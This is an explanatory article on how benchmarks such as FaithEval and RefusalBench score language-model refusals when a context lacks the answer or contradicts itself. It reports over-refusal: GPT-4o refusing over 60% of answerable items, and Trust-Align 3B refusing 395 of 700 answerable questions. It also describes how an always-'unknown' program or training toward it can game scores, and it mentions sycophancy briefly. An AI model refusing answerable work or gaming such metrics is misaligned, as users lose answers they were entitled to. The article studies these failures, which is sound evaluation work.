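# Scoring a language model's refusals when the context has no answer or contradicts itself

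## Answers, refusals and the two meanings of ground truth

A language model that lacks the information to answer a question can decline to answer it. Several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure whether models do this, and some pair each question with a text that omits the answer. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 4,900 questions, includes the question "Which group of commuters in Dallas in 2009 is larger: carpooling or transit?" The accompanying text gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove to work alone in 2009 (78.5%), but its figures for carpooling (12.8%) and transit (3.5%) are estimates for 2015. The expected response is therefore "unknown", and a model that responds "carpooling" gets the item wrong.

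The text does not establish whether carpoolers outnumbered transit riders in 2009, and the prompt tells the model to use only the text and to respond "unknown" if the information is not there. "Carpooling" is still a plausible response, because carpoolers outnumbered transit riders by more than three to one in 2015 and the order was probably the same six years earlier.

A response of this kind, in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the information, is a refusal. Many papers call it abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and traces the reasons to the query, the model and human values. A query may be ambiguous, or come with too little context or with conflicting information. A model may not be confident enough of its answer. Human values are the reason when an answer could do harm, but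 refusals of harmful requests are a separate subject with separate tests. In the Dallas item the reason lies in the query, because the text supplied with it doesn't contain the 2009 figures.

Items like this one imitate retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way of using language models. A component called the retriever searches the web or a private collection of documents for passages related to the user's question. The system then puts those passages into the prompt as context, and the language model writes its answer from them. This gives the model access to material that wasn't in its training data. It also makes the answer depend on what the retriever finds, and a passage can be closely related to a question without answering it. Ming and colleagues point out that documents on the internet vary in credibility, and that long retrieved passages may omit key details, contradict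 one another or repeat false claims.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

A response is faithful if it agrees with the supplied context, whether or not the context is true. It is factually accurate if it agrees with the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with questions about the Olympics in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for hallucination (content that a model makes up). In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the games took place according to the document. A model that responds "Paris" is factually accurate but unfaithful. In another example, there is no document, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest summer games. By the end of 2024 that answer was out of date, but the model had not made it up, because the answer was consistent with its training data.

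FaithEval tests faithfulness with three types of flawed context:

- An *unanswerable context* is related to the question but lacks the information needed to answer it, as in the Dallas item.
- An *inconsistent context* consists of two or more texts that support different answers to the same question. FaithEval asks for the name of the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* and supplies one document that names it Richard Parker and another that names it William Shakespeare. The model should report the conflict.
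- A *counterfactual context* supports an answer that contradicts well-known facts. FaithEval asks why a tree branch floats on water, with four options to choose from, and supplies a text about the magnetic properties of wood. The model should choose "wood is magnetic".

Inconsistent and counterfactual contexts are easy to confuse because both contain fabricated evidence. Ming and colleagues distinguish them by whether the question can be answered without any text. General science can explain why a branch floats. Most of the questions for inconsistent contexts are more like "who purchased the remaining 4 packages available to broadcasters?", which makes no sense until a text supplies the setting. The tiger example is something of an exception, and they concede that it can look contrived.

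In all three examples, the response that FaithEval marks wrong is true or probably true. Richard Parker is the tiger's name in the novel, wood is buoyant, and carpooling was very likely the larger group. FaithEval rewards a model for staying within the supplied text even when the model could have answered correctly without it. Whether a user wants this depends on the use. Someone who asks about a contract's terms wants those terms, however odd they are, but a person with a medical question probably does not want a false claim repeated just because a retriever found it. Bang and colleagues similarly note that when a source contradicts a well-known fact, the developer has to decide whether following the instruction or getting the fact right matters more in the application.

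### The answer key and the behaviour label

When a context is flawed, the correct answer and what the model should do are separate pieces of information. The *answer key* is the correct answer, which a grader uses to mark a response right or wrong. The *behaviour label* in the benchmark specifies what the model should do with the item: answer, refuse or report a conflict. An ordinary exam question needs only the answer key, because the candidate should always give the correct answer.

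The Dallas item has the label "refuse" and no answer key. If the prompt forbids refusal and the model answers "transit", nothing in the text allows a grader to mark that answer right or wrong. FaithEval made its unanswerable items from answerable ones by removing the evidence from their texts. But it judges answerability by the supplied text alone, so the original answer no longer counts as correct.

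"Ground truth" can mean either the answer key or the label, and papers about the same items use it differently. Ming and colleagues describe every FaithEval item as a context, a question and a ground truth answer, which for an unanswerable context is the word "unknown". Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, write that FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent items "lack ground truth". They mean that these items have no answer key, though the items still have the label "should refuse". They need a key because their proposed measure, the Refusal Index, compares how likely a model is to refuse a question with how likely it is to get the question wrong, and they can't determine from "unknown" which answers would be wrong.

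Other papers mostly use "ground truth" as Ming and colleagues do. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions, and the ground truth for every unanswerable one is the option "I don't know" or "none of the above". In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compare each refusal with a "ground-truth refusal category". Readers have to check which of the two meanings is intended each time they see the phrase.

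Behaviour labels vary in detail. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) labels each item by whether the model should abstain. Muhamed and colleagues also record the reason. They take questions that models can answer and alter the question or the text in one of six ways. If the altered text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, the model should refuse because the text contradicts itself. If the name of the chief executive is absent, it should refuse because information is missing. Each type of alteration comes in three strengths, and the label for the mildest is "answer", because a competent model should be able to answer despite the flaw.

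Labels are judgements by the people or programs that built the items, and some are doubtful. When an expert checked 180 altered items from each of the two RefusalBench test sets, 93.1% passed in the set with one document per question and 88.3% in the set with several.

The following table shows which types of item have a key and which have a label. It includes closed-book questions, which come without context, so the model must answer from what it learned in training.

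| Type of item | Answer key | Behaviour label |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a sound context | The answer in the text | Answer |
| Question with an unanswerable context | None | Refuse |
| Question with an inconsistent context | None, since each text supports a different answer | Report the conflict |
| Question with a counterfactual context | The answer in the text, although it is false | Answer |
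| Closed-book question | The true answer | Depends on what the model knows |

The closed-book question is nearly the reverse of the Dallas item. It has a key, but no single label suits every model. In Pan and colleagues' view, a model should refuse the questions it would get wrong and answer those it would get right. The same question may then call for an answer from one model and a refusal from another.

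### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

With a behaviour label, a researcher can sort every response into one of four outcomes without knowing any correct answers.

| | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Should refuse** | Correct refusal (*a*) | Missed refusal (*b*) |
| **Should answer** | False refusal (*c*) | Answer where one was due (*d*) |

The table has no row for items where the model should report a conflict. Researchers often count such a report as a refusal. Muhamed and colleagues have a refusal code for contradictions, and Wen and colleagues list conflicting conclusions as a form of abstention.

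Scoring also requires deciding what counts as a refusal. Wen and colleagues describe a model that responds "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be" and then offers an answer. They call this partial abstention. The table has no category for it, so a grader must count it as either an answer or a refusal.

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for the number of responses with each outcome, the basic rates are:

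- **Refusal rate**, the share of all items that the model refuses: (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).
- **Refusal recall**, the share of items to be refused that the model does refuse: *a* / (*a* + *b*).
- **Missed refusal rate**, the share of items to be refused that the model answers: *b* / (*a* + *b*), which is 1 minus the recall.
- **Refusal precision**, the share of refusals that fall on items to be refused: *a* / (*a* + *c*).
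- **False refusal rate**, the share of items to be answered that the model refuses: *c* / (*c* + *d*). A high value is the mark of over-refusal.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shows how much these rates can differ. On the single-document set of RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues found that it missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The set's 1,600 items are split about evenly among the three strengths of alteration, and only the mildest calls for an answer, so about two in three items call for a refusal. Per 300 items, then, GPT-4o refused about 191 of the 200 it should have refused and at least 60 of the 100 it should have answered. If it wrongly refused exactly 60, its refusal rate was about 84%, its recall about 96% and its precision about 76%.

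A weakness of precision is that it depends on the mix of items as well as on the model. If the set had contained 100 items to refuse and 200 to answer, and GPT-4o had refused the same proportion of each kind as before, its recall and false refusal rate would be unchanged, but its precision would fall to about 44%.

This affects how to read *AbstentionBench* (2025), which reports precision close to 1 for most models on most of its datasets and concludes that models rarely over-refuse. That conclusion is weaker for datasets with few answerable questions, because they give a model little chance to refuse wrongly. The 60% figure for GPT-4o probably overstates how often the model would refuse a plain question with a clean text, because every answerable item in RefusalBench contains a deliberately added mild flaw.

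The names of these rates are not standard either. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention rate" for refusal recall and "over-abstention rate" for the false refusal rate. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* uses "abstention rate" for the refusal rate, which is the share of all questions that the model refuses. A model that refuses every question scores 100% on both measures, but if it should refuse half the questions in a test and refuses exactly those, its refusal recall is 100% and its refusal rate is 50%.

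None of the five rates measures whether an answer is right. A model could refuse every item it should, answer all the others wrongly, and still have perfect recall and precision and no false refusals. To catch this, a researcher needs an answer key to split the answers in cell *d* into right and wrong ones. For this reason, Pan and colleagues grade each response as correct, incorrect or refused. When the context is unanswerable, the answers in cell *b* cannot be split this way because there is no key.

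A model's accuracy and refusal recall can differ a good deal. *AbstentionBench*, which reports them separately, gives DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, an average accuracy of 0.81 and an average refusal recall of 0.46. OpenAI's o1 has almost the same accuracy, 0.80, but a recall of 0.66.

Some papers combine the two meanings of ground truth in one number. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* counts a response as accurate if it is a correct answer or a correct refusal, so its accuracy depends on the answer key for some items and the behaviour label for others. Its "hallucination rate" includes only answers to questions the model should have refused, so a wrong answer to an answerable question lowers accuracy but does not count as a hallucination. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* counts both errors as "false positives". Its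 "precision" is the share of the model's answers that are correct, which differs from refusal precision.

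## How FaithEval makes and grades flawed contexts

Ming and colleagues made FaithEval by adapting older benchmarks. The unanswerable and inconsistent items come from ten datasets in which each question has a text that answers it: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SearchQA, HotpotQA, BioASQ, DROP, RACE and TextbookQA. The texts include news stories, biomedical literature and school textbooks. Each dataset supplied around 240 unanswerable items and 150 inconsistent ones, for totals of about 2,400 and 1,500. The other 1,000 or so items are counterfactual, and their questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions without accompanying texts.

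GPT-4o wrote or rewrote all the new texts. In preliminary tests, Ming and colleagues found its texts more coherent, valid and complex than those from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. They also had GPT-4o briefly justify why each text met the requirements, and found that this made the texts considerably better.

### Removing the evidence

To make an unanswerable item, Ming and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text, a question and the answer that the text supported. They instructed it to go through the text sentence by sentence and delete only the sentences that mentioned the answer. It could replace a deleted sentence to keep the text coherent, but it was told to keep most of the text unchanged.

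This procedure targets mentions of the answer, but a text can support an answer without mentioning it. For example, if the question is how many of its ten matches a team lost, and the sentence giving the answer as four is deleted, readers can still work it out from another sentence reporting that the team won six and drew none. The instructions also required only that the new text not support the *original* answer, so it could in principle support a different one. The later checks had to catch both kinds of mistake.

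The first check was automatic and used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, as an LLM judge, meaning a language model that classifies or grades text. When GPT-4o had invented a new answer, the judge checked that the new text supported only that answer. When the text was meant to be unanswerable, the judge checked that it supported no answer. Ming and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because its verdicts matched GPT-4o's more than 95% of the time. That makes it a good substitute for GPT-4o but a less independent check on GPT-4o's writing, since both models may miss the same leftover evidence.

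Three human workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, provided the more independent check. An item stayed in the benchmark if a majority of them judged it valid. For the unanswerable items, Ming and colleagues report over 98% agreement, which they describe in one passage as agreement *with* the annotators and in another as agreement *among* them. These differ because annotators can agree with one another that an item is bad. On either reading, the figure suggests that bad items were rare, but it is not an error rate for the finished set.

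### Adding a rival answer

To make an inconsistent item, GPT-4o first invented a false answer to the question. Ming and colleagues instructed it to choose one that challenges common sense or well-known facts, such as London for the capital of the United States. GPT-4o then rewrote the text to support only the invented answer, replacing every mention of the old one. Finally, the researchers joined the rewritten text to the original, so the model under test receives two documents that are nearly identical except for the answer.

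In one item, a university's tuition for 2012–13 is 38,000 in both documents, but the total cost of attendance is 57,000 in one and 100,000 in the other. In another item, both documents describe a nationwide switch due on February 17, but Congress delayed it in one and the Television Broadcasters Union delayed it in the other. Few people know the right answers to such questions, so most of the invented answers are false but not absurd, regardless of what the instructions asked for.

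Some items contain two answers that don't contradict each other. The question "Where can I get a free computer?" comes with a document in which Wake Forest University gives new students an IBM ThinkPad, and an altered copy in which Harvard gives them a MacBook Pro. Both could be true, but FaithEval would still mark a model wrong for naming the two universities instead of reporting a conflict.

Ming and colleagues kept the documents this similar so that the altered text would stay coherent and a model trained on the source dataset couldn't rely on a memorised answer. The similarity may make the conflict easier to find than in practice, where two web pages that disagree usually also differ in wording, length and emphasis.

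Every inconsistent item depends on a rewritten text, so a model could fail because that text is confusing. Ming and colleagues tested this by giving models each document on its own. Most models scored no worse on the altered text than on the original, and Cohere's Command R scored higher, with 88% against 81%. The difficulty is therefore in noticing that the two documents disagree.

The crowd workers checked every inconsistent item, because Ming and colleagues considered these the hardest to validate. About 1,500 passed.

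### Counterfactual items

For each ARC-Challenge question, Ming and colleagues picked a wrong option at random, and GPT-4o wrote a multi-paragraph text supporting it. A sentence or two supplied the false evidence. Other paragraphs discussed the general topic as a distraction, and the text was not to mention or support any other option. The text about magnetic wood, for example, describes 16th-century philosophers watching wooden objects near lodestones and Scandinavian shipbuilders working with magnetised timber.

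Unlike the other items, these have an answer key, and Ming and colleagues added no instruction about refusals or conflicts to the questions.

They also used a simpler check here, passing a text if it contained all the words of the chosen option. In a pilot study, this rule agreed almost perfectly with human judgement. In an appendix, they report a further check for the answer phrase itself, which 68.9% of texts passed. Their main finding also held on the items that passed.

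Without any text, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly. With the counterfactual text, it chose the option that the text supported only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample of the items. GPT-4o ranked first of 18 models on the original questions and seventeenth on the counterfactual ones. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, rose from eighth to first.

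Phi-3-mini also had the lowest score on both the unanswerable items (6.3%) and the inconsistent ones (2.6%). A model that returns whatever answer the text seems to offer would produce this pattern, because it would do well when the text supports a false answer and badly when the right response is to give no answer. Ming and colleagues compare companies' best models using an average over the three types of item, which combines abilities that can conflict.

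### What happens to the original answers

GPT-4o returned each item as a structured record. For an unanswerable item, the record held the question, the "old answer", the modified text, the justification and a note on whether a new sentence had replaced a deleted one. For an inconsistent item, it held both the old and new answers. Ming and colleagues therefore had the source answers while building the benchmark.

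Their scoring does not use those answers. The paper does not describe the fields of the released files, so it is unclear from the paper whether the files include the old answers. A researcher who needs the old answers can in principle look up each question in its source dataset.

FaithEval's accuracy counts all wrong answers as the same failure, and comparing them with the old answers would make the results more informative. If a model answers an unanswerable question with the exact answer GPT-4o removed, that answer probably came from its training or from evidence left in the context. Any other answer is more likely to be a guess or a misreading. For inconsistent items, the two old answers would show which document the model followed.

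### Grading by keyword

Ming and colleagues gave all the unanswerable items the same "unknown" instruction as the Dallas item. For inconsistent items, they instead told the model to respond "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information or multiple answers. Every prompt also asked for the exact answer, based only on the context.

The prompt therefore indicates which kind of flaw to look for. Prompts for the unanswerable items don't mention conflicts, and prompts for the inconsistent items don't mention missing information. A real retrieval system can't include this hint because nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with the passages it finds.

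A program then searches each response for keywords. Under the strict rule, a response is correct if it contains "unknown" or "conflict", whichever the item calls for. Ming and colleagues also report scores under a lenient rule with longer lists, which they compiled from the phrases that models actually used:

- **For unanswerable items:** "unknown", "no answer", "no information", "not", "unclear".
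- **For inconsistent items:** "conflict", "conflicting", "disagreement", "inconsistent", "contradictory", "contradiction", "inconsistency", "two answers", "2 answers", "multiple answers".

Even the strict rule can mistake an answer for a correct refusal. It would accept "the 2009 figures are unknown, but carpooling was larger", and it could accept an ordinary answer to a question about a war because the answer mentions "the conflict". Such cases are probably rare when models follow the instruction and respond with a word or two, but they become more likely as responses grow longer.

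A more serious weakness of the lenient list for unanswerable items is that it includes the word "not". This matches genuine refusals such as "the context does not give this information", but it also matches "carpooling, not transit", where the model answered when it should have refused. Ming and colleagues do not specify whether the program matches whole words or just the letters. If it matches just the letters, answers containing "another" or "nothing" would also count as refusals.

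The lenient rule raises some models' scores far more than others. Phi-3-medium rises from 7.4% under the strict rule to 25.3% under the lenient one. Mistral-7B, a small model, rises from 29.0% to 39.5% and overtakes two Llama models of similar size. The two smaller Phi models gain about seven points each. None of the other 14 models gains more than about two points, and GPT-4o gains only 0.2.

Phi-3-medium's true refusal recall could be anywhere in that range, or outside it. Some of the extra responses are surely refusals in the model's own words, and others may be answers that happen to contain "not". On items drawn from NewsQA, its score goes from 6.0% to 36.0% depending on the rule, so the model appears either to almost never refuse or to refuse about a third of the time. Only a person or a better classifier could determine the true rate by reading the responses. Later researchers have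 used LLM judges to do this.

Ming and colleagues correctly conclude that scores are stable for most models, citing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples. The exceptions are all small models, so the choice of rule matters most when comparing small models.

The inconsistent items don't have this problem. The strict and lenient averages match to a tenth of a percentage point for 17 of the 18 models and differ by 0.1 points for the other, Mixtral 8x7B. Models that didn't answer "conflict" hardly ever used any of the other listed phrases for it.

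### The results of 2024

Ming and colleagues tested models released up to September 2024. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly useful as a baseline. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Model | Unanswerable, strict | Unanswerable, lenient | Inconsistent, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 63.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 59.9 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6 | 54.8 | 24.9 |
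| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 49.1 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 48.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4 | 25.3 | 4.0 |

The best models handled conflicts well but answered more than a third of the questions they should have refused. The two abilities did not always go together. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, came third on the unanswerable items but recognised only a quarter of the conflicts. GPT-4 Turbo recognised most conflicts but refused fewer than half of the unanswerable questions.

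Accuracy on the original texts was also a poor predictor of accuracy on the unanswerable versions. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original texts, close to the best model's 80.1%. Its strict score on the unanswerable versions was 68.4 points lower, the largest gap of any model. The smallest gap was 13.6 points.

Refusal rates also differ widely between the source datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o refused 81.2% of the unanswerable questions from HotpotQA but only 18.0% of those from SearchQA, and no model reached 25% on SearchQA. Ming and colleagues note that SearchQA was hard for models in general but do not explain why. Perhaps its questions are easy to answer from memory. Or GPT-4o may have left more evidence behind in these texts, which come from a search engine and may repeat the same facts in several places. In that case, some of the "missed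 refusals" would be reasonable answers. Without SearchQA, the averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be 66.5% and 64.3%, about four to five points higher.

### Step-by-step prompting

Asking a model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) often improves its answers to hard questions. When Ming and colleagues tried this on FaithEval, scores rose on both unanswerable and inconsistent items across several model families. The best score on unanswerable items was 71.8%.

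It is less clear that reasoning caused the improvement. The prompt asked for a brief answer first and an explanation afterwards. Models write their responses in order, so the explanation could not have influenced the brief answer. The request for an explanation may have made models more careful from the start. But the grader accepts a response that contains the keyword anywhere, and an explanation gives the model more chances to write "unknown" or "conflict". A model might answer "carpooling", then note in its explanation that the 2009 figures are unknown, and receive credit for a refusal. Grading the brief answer separately would show how much of the gain came from keywords in the explanation.

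Ming and colleagues also let models choose their words with some randomness instead of always taking the likeliest one. This raised scores only slightly.

### Scores since 2024

On the inconsistent items, newer models have come close to a perfect score. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report on a family of models that the information company Thomson Reuters trained from the open-weight Qwen models. Their results include six FaithEval scores, all for inconsistent items:

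| Model | Inconsistent items (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 99.3 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 99.1 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 99.1 |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 96.9 |
| Snowdon-1.1-Small | 96.7 |

The developers made the Snowdon models by retraining the two Qwen models to change their values. All six models, including those with 35 billion parameters, score higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024.

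If each model answered all 1,500 items, the three large ones missed between 10 and 14 each. A difference of three or four items is too small to rank them. With so few misses, the quality of the items matters more, since some misses may come from items in which both answers could be true.

It is uncertain how comparable these scores are with those from 2024. Chen and colleagues ran FaithEval with ready-made task code through Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They describe the metric as accuracy with "task-specific scoring", which doesn't specify the prompt's wording or which phrases counted as correct. The list of phrases probably makes little difference, because the strict and lenient rules gave the same results on these items in 2024. The prompt could matter more, since a model told to look for conflicts has an easier task.

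Two other differences favour the newer models. They can reason before they answer, so they can compare the two documents first, whereas Ming and colleagues' main results come from direct answers. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so its items may be in the newer models' training data. The rise from 94.4% to 99.3% probably reflects real progress, but it is not a precise measure of it.

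None of this shows how newer models do on the unanswerable items, where even the best models of 2024 scored about 30 points lower than on the inconsistent ones. Chen and colleagues list both sets among their benchmarks, but their table of results by benchmark has a row only for the inconsistent items. Their broader comparison gives each model a single factuality score, such as 71.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. That score covers both FaithEval and a test of closed-book factual recall, so readers can't tell from it how often a model refused an unanswerable question.

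For the counterfactual items, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports results for small models before and after various kinds of training. It measures an "update rate", roughly how often a model adopts the answer in the text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 68.4% before this training and 71.6% after the most successful method. Both figures are well above GPT-4o's 47.5% from 2024, but the comparison is loose because the study scores answers differently, using a program to extract the letter of the chosen option from the response.

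Even though these items have an answer key, the extraction step affected the results. The ranking of two training methods was not stable when the researchers changed how they extracted the letter and which questions they treated as already known to the model, so they made no claim about which method was better. When the extraction changed, the untrained model still scored lowest, and models trained on conflicts between text and memory still scored highest.

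### The cost of the conflict instruction

Telling a model to look for conflicts may lead it to report some where there are none. Ming and colleagues checked this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the best models on the inconsistent items. They gave both models the original, sound texts, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the "conflict" instruction added. With the instruction, Claude's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.85 and GPT-4o's from 0.85 to 0.83.

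If the check covered 150 questions from each of the ten datasets, Claude lost about 75 correct answers out of 1,500 and GPT-4o about 30. The decline was somewhat uneven, though Ming and colleagues call it consistent. Each model did worse on eight of the ten datasets. Claude's accuracy fell by ten points on DROP, which often requires arithmetic, but rose by two on SQuAD and stayed the same on TriviaQA. GPT-4o improved by two points on both DROP and RACE.

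Ming and colleagues interpret the decline as sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to expect. A simpler explanation is that the instruction allows an extra response, which the model sometimes gives by mistake. The accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or how many of the new errors were false reports of a conflict rather than ordinary wrong answers. Some of the false reports might even be defensible, since the instruction also covers "multiple answers" and a text with no conflict may well mention more than one candidate.

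FaithEval's headline score leaves out this five-point loss, so Claude still scores 94.4% on the inconsistent items. The check also covers only two models and one of the two instructions. Ming and colleagues report no such check for the "unknown" instruction, so their results do not show how many answerable questions a model wrongly refuses when it is allowed to answer "unknown".

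## Why a test made only of such items cannot score refusals

FaithEval's scores on the unanswerable and inconsistent items measure refusal recall under the "unknown" and "conflict" instructions. The counterfactual items call for an answer, but their prompts don't give the model an option to refuse, so they can't show whether offering that option makes it refuse questions it should answer.

Recall is useful to know because a model with low recall will make up answers when a retriever returns the wrong passage. But recall depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

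A prompt can also raise recall while leading the model to refuse answerable questions. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft and gave models passages from the game's wiki. With their standard prompt, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, refused 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. With a prompt template that other researchers had written for a model trained to abstain, it refused 75.7% of them but attempted only 75.9% of the answerable questions. A test made only of unanswerable questions would have shown the 40-point gain in recall but not the refusals of answerable questions.

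### The model that always refuses

If every item calls for a refusal, cells *c* and *d* of the four-outcome table are empty, and false refusals cannot occur. Refusal precision, *a* / (*a* + *c*), becomes *a* / *a*, which is 1 for any model that refuses at least once. The false refusal rate, *c* / (*c* + *d*), becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so reporting it as 0% would be a mistake.

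A one-line program that prints "unknown" would score 100% on FaithEval's unanswerable items, 38 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt for each set includes the expected word, so a slightly longer program could copy it and score 100% on the inconsistent items too. Neither program is a good model, but training can push a real model part of the way towards them, and that would raise its score.

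Researchers often combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in an F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. F1 normally penalises a model that refuses everything, but when *P* is always 1, it reduces to 2*R* / (1 + *R*). This rises with recall, so F1 ranks the models exactly as recall does.

Suppose model A refuses 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and model B refuses all 100. B has the higher F1, 1.00 against 0.75. Suppose the test also includes 100 answerable questions, and A refuses 10 of them while B refuses all 100.

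| | A, 100 items | B, 100 items | A, 200 items | B, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Missed refusals | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| False refusals | Not possible | Not possible | 10 | 100 |
| Refusal precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Refusal recall | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

B still has perfect recall, but half of its refusals are now wrong, and A moves ahead by 0.71 to 0.67.

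That is a narrow lead over a model that never answers. The formula for refusal F1 doesn't count the 90 answerable questions that A attempted. If A had refused 20 answerable questions instead of 10, the two models would have tied, and if it had refused more than 20, B would have scored higher. The margin also depends on the ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions. The models differ much more clearly in their false refusal rates, which are 10% for A and 100% for B, and in F1 for the decision to answer, which is 0.78 for A and 0 for B.

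Rankings of real models can change in the same way. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. When models received retrieved passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had the highest refusal recall, 87.7%, but attempted the fewest answerable questions, 78.7%. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning had a recall of 83.3% and attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions. Most users would probably prefer Gemma 4 31B, although it had also helped check the benchmark's questions, which may have favoured it.

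Trust-Align 3B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer only from retrieved documents, is a more extreme case. Its recall was 89.3%, against 35.7% for the original model, but it refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Those 395 were only slightly harder than average, since the 40 configurations averaged 65.7% accuracy on them and 68.5% on all 700. Missing passages don't explain most of the refusals either. The retriever found the passage with the answer for 91% of the 700 questions, so Trust-Align 3B must have had that passage for at least about 330 of the 395 it refused.

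A model that refuses more is not always worse. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares training methods using a refusal test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One method, Recall Rewrite, produced the most refusals in a separate test of factual accuracy and had the highest recall in the refusal test. The results suggest a trade-off with precision, but the method still had the best F1 in every part of the refusal test. F1 is lenient towards frequent refusal, as B's 0.67 shows, so this is only moderate evidence that the extra refusals were worthwhile. Without the answerable questions, the test would have given no evidence about whether they were.

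### Forced answers that are all wrong

Measures that compare refusals with errors, such as Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index, require a *forced answer* to each refused question and an answer key to grade that answer. A forced answer is the one the model gives when the prompt forbids it to refuse.

For example, suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 closed-book questions. When forced to answer those 40, it gets 30 wrong, or 75%. Of the 60 it chose to answer, it gets 15 wrong, or 25%. The model mostly refuses questions it doesn't know, but it also refuses 10 it could have answered correctly.

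Now suppose the same model refuses 40 of 100 unanswerable items. Graded against "unknown", the 40 forced answers and the 60 answers it gave freely are all wrong, so the error rate is 100% in both groups. It would be the same if the model had refused 40 questions at random, or the 40 on which its guesses were least plausible. Because every answer is wrong, the error rate cannot be higher on the questions the model is more inclined to refuse.

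Inconsistent items have the same problem. Adding behaviour labels doesn't help, because the labels are also the same for every item. The test needs a set of questions on which some forced answers are right and others are wrong. Pan and colleagues supplied these by mixing FaithEval's items with PreciseWikiQA, a set of closed-book questions based on Wikipedia.

A researcher could instead grade against the original answers, as *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) does. It pairs each question with one context that contains the key information and another that lacks it, and grades the responses to both against the same answer.

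With such a key, error does vary, but some of the variation is luck. A model that guesses on a question with two options, such as the Dallas item, will be right about half the time. Open questions also allow some lucky guesses. Thakur and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from wiki pages created after March 2025, and the training data of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B ends in June 2024. Without any passages, the model still scored 19.8% on these questions when the judges compared its answers with the later pages. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to correct guesses based on the game's older rules.

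A measure that compares refusals with errors also conflicts with FaithEval's instructions when the question has an original answer. If a model learned that answer in training but refuses because the text doesn't contain it, the model has followed the instructions. The measure would still count the refusal against it, because its forced answer would have been right.

### Questions a model can answer from memory

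FaithEval's instructions restrict models to the context, so "refuse" is a fair label for its unanswerable items. Without that restriction, refusing may not always be right when the context lacks the answer.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, repeating some of them. One question was which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for. Without context, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers". When given retrieved passages that lacked the relevant fact, it answered "Not enough information".

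Fasolino also gave the model three true but off-topic passages with each question, and the model abstained in all 147 runs. Without context, it answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 runs and never abstained. If the label depends only on the passages, all the refusals were correct and the model's recall was 100%. If the label depends on what the model knows, about 123 of the 147 refusals were false.

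The comparison is not strict, because the instructions differed. With passages, the model was told to answer based "ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. Without passages, it was told to answer from its own knowledge. Fasolino concludes that the model obeyed the first instruction absolutely. That fits the results, but the experiment doesn't show what the model would have done with the same passages and a looser prompt. The experiment also covers only one small model, and its off-topic passages are easier to recognise as useless than FaithEval's texts, which stay close to the question.

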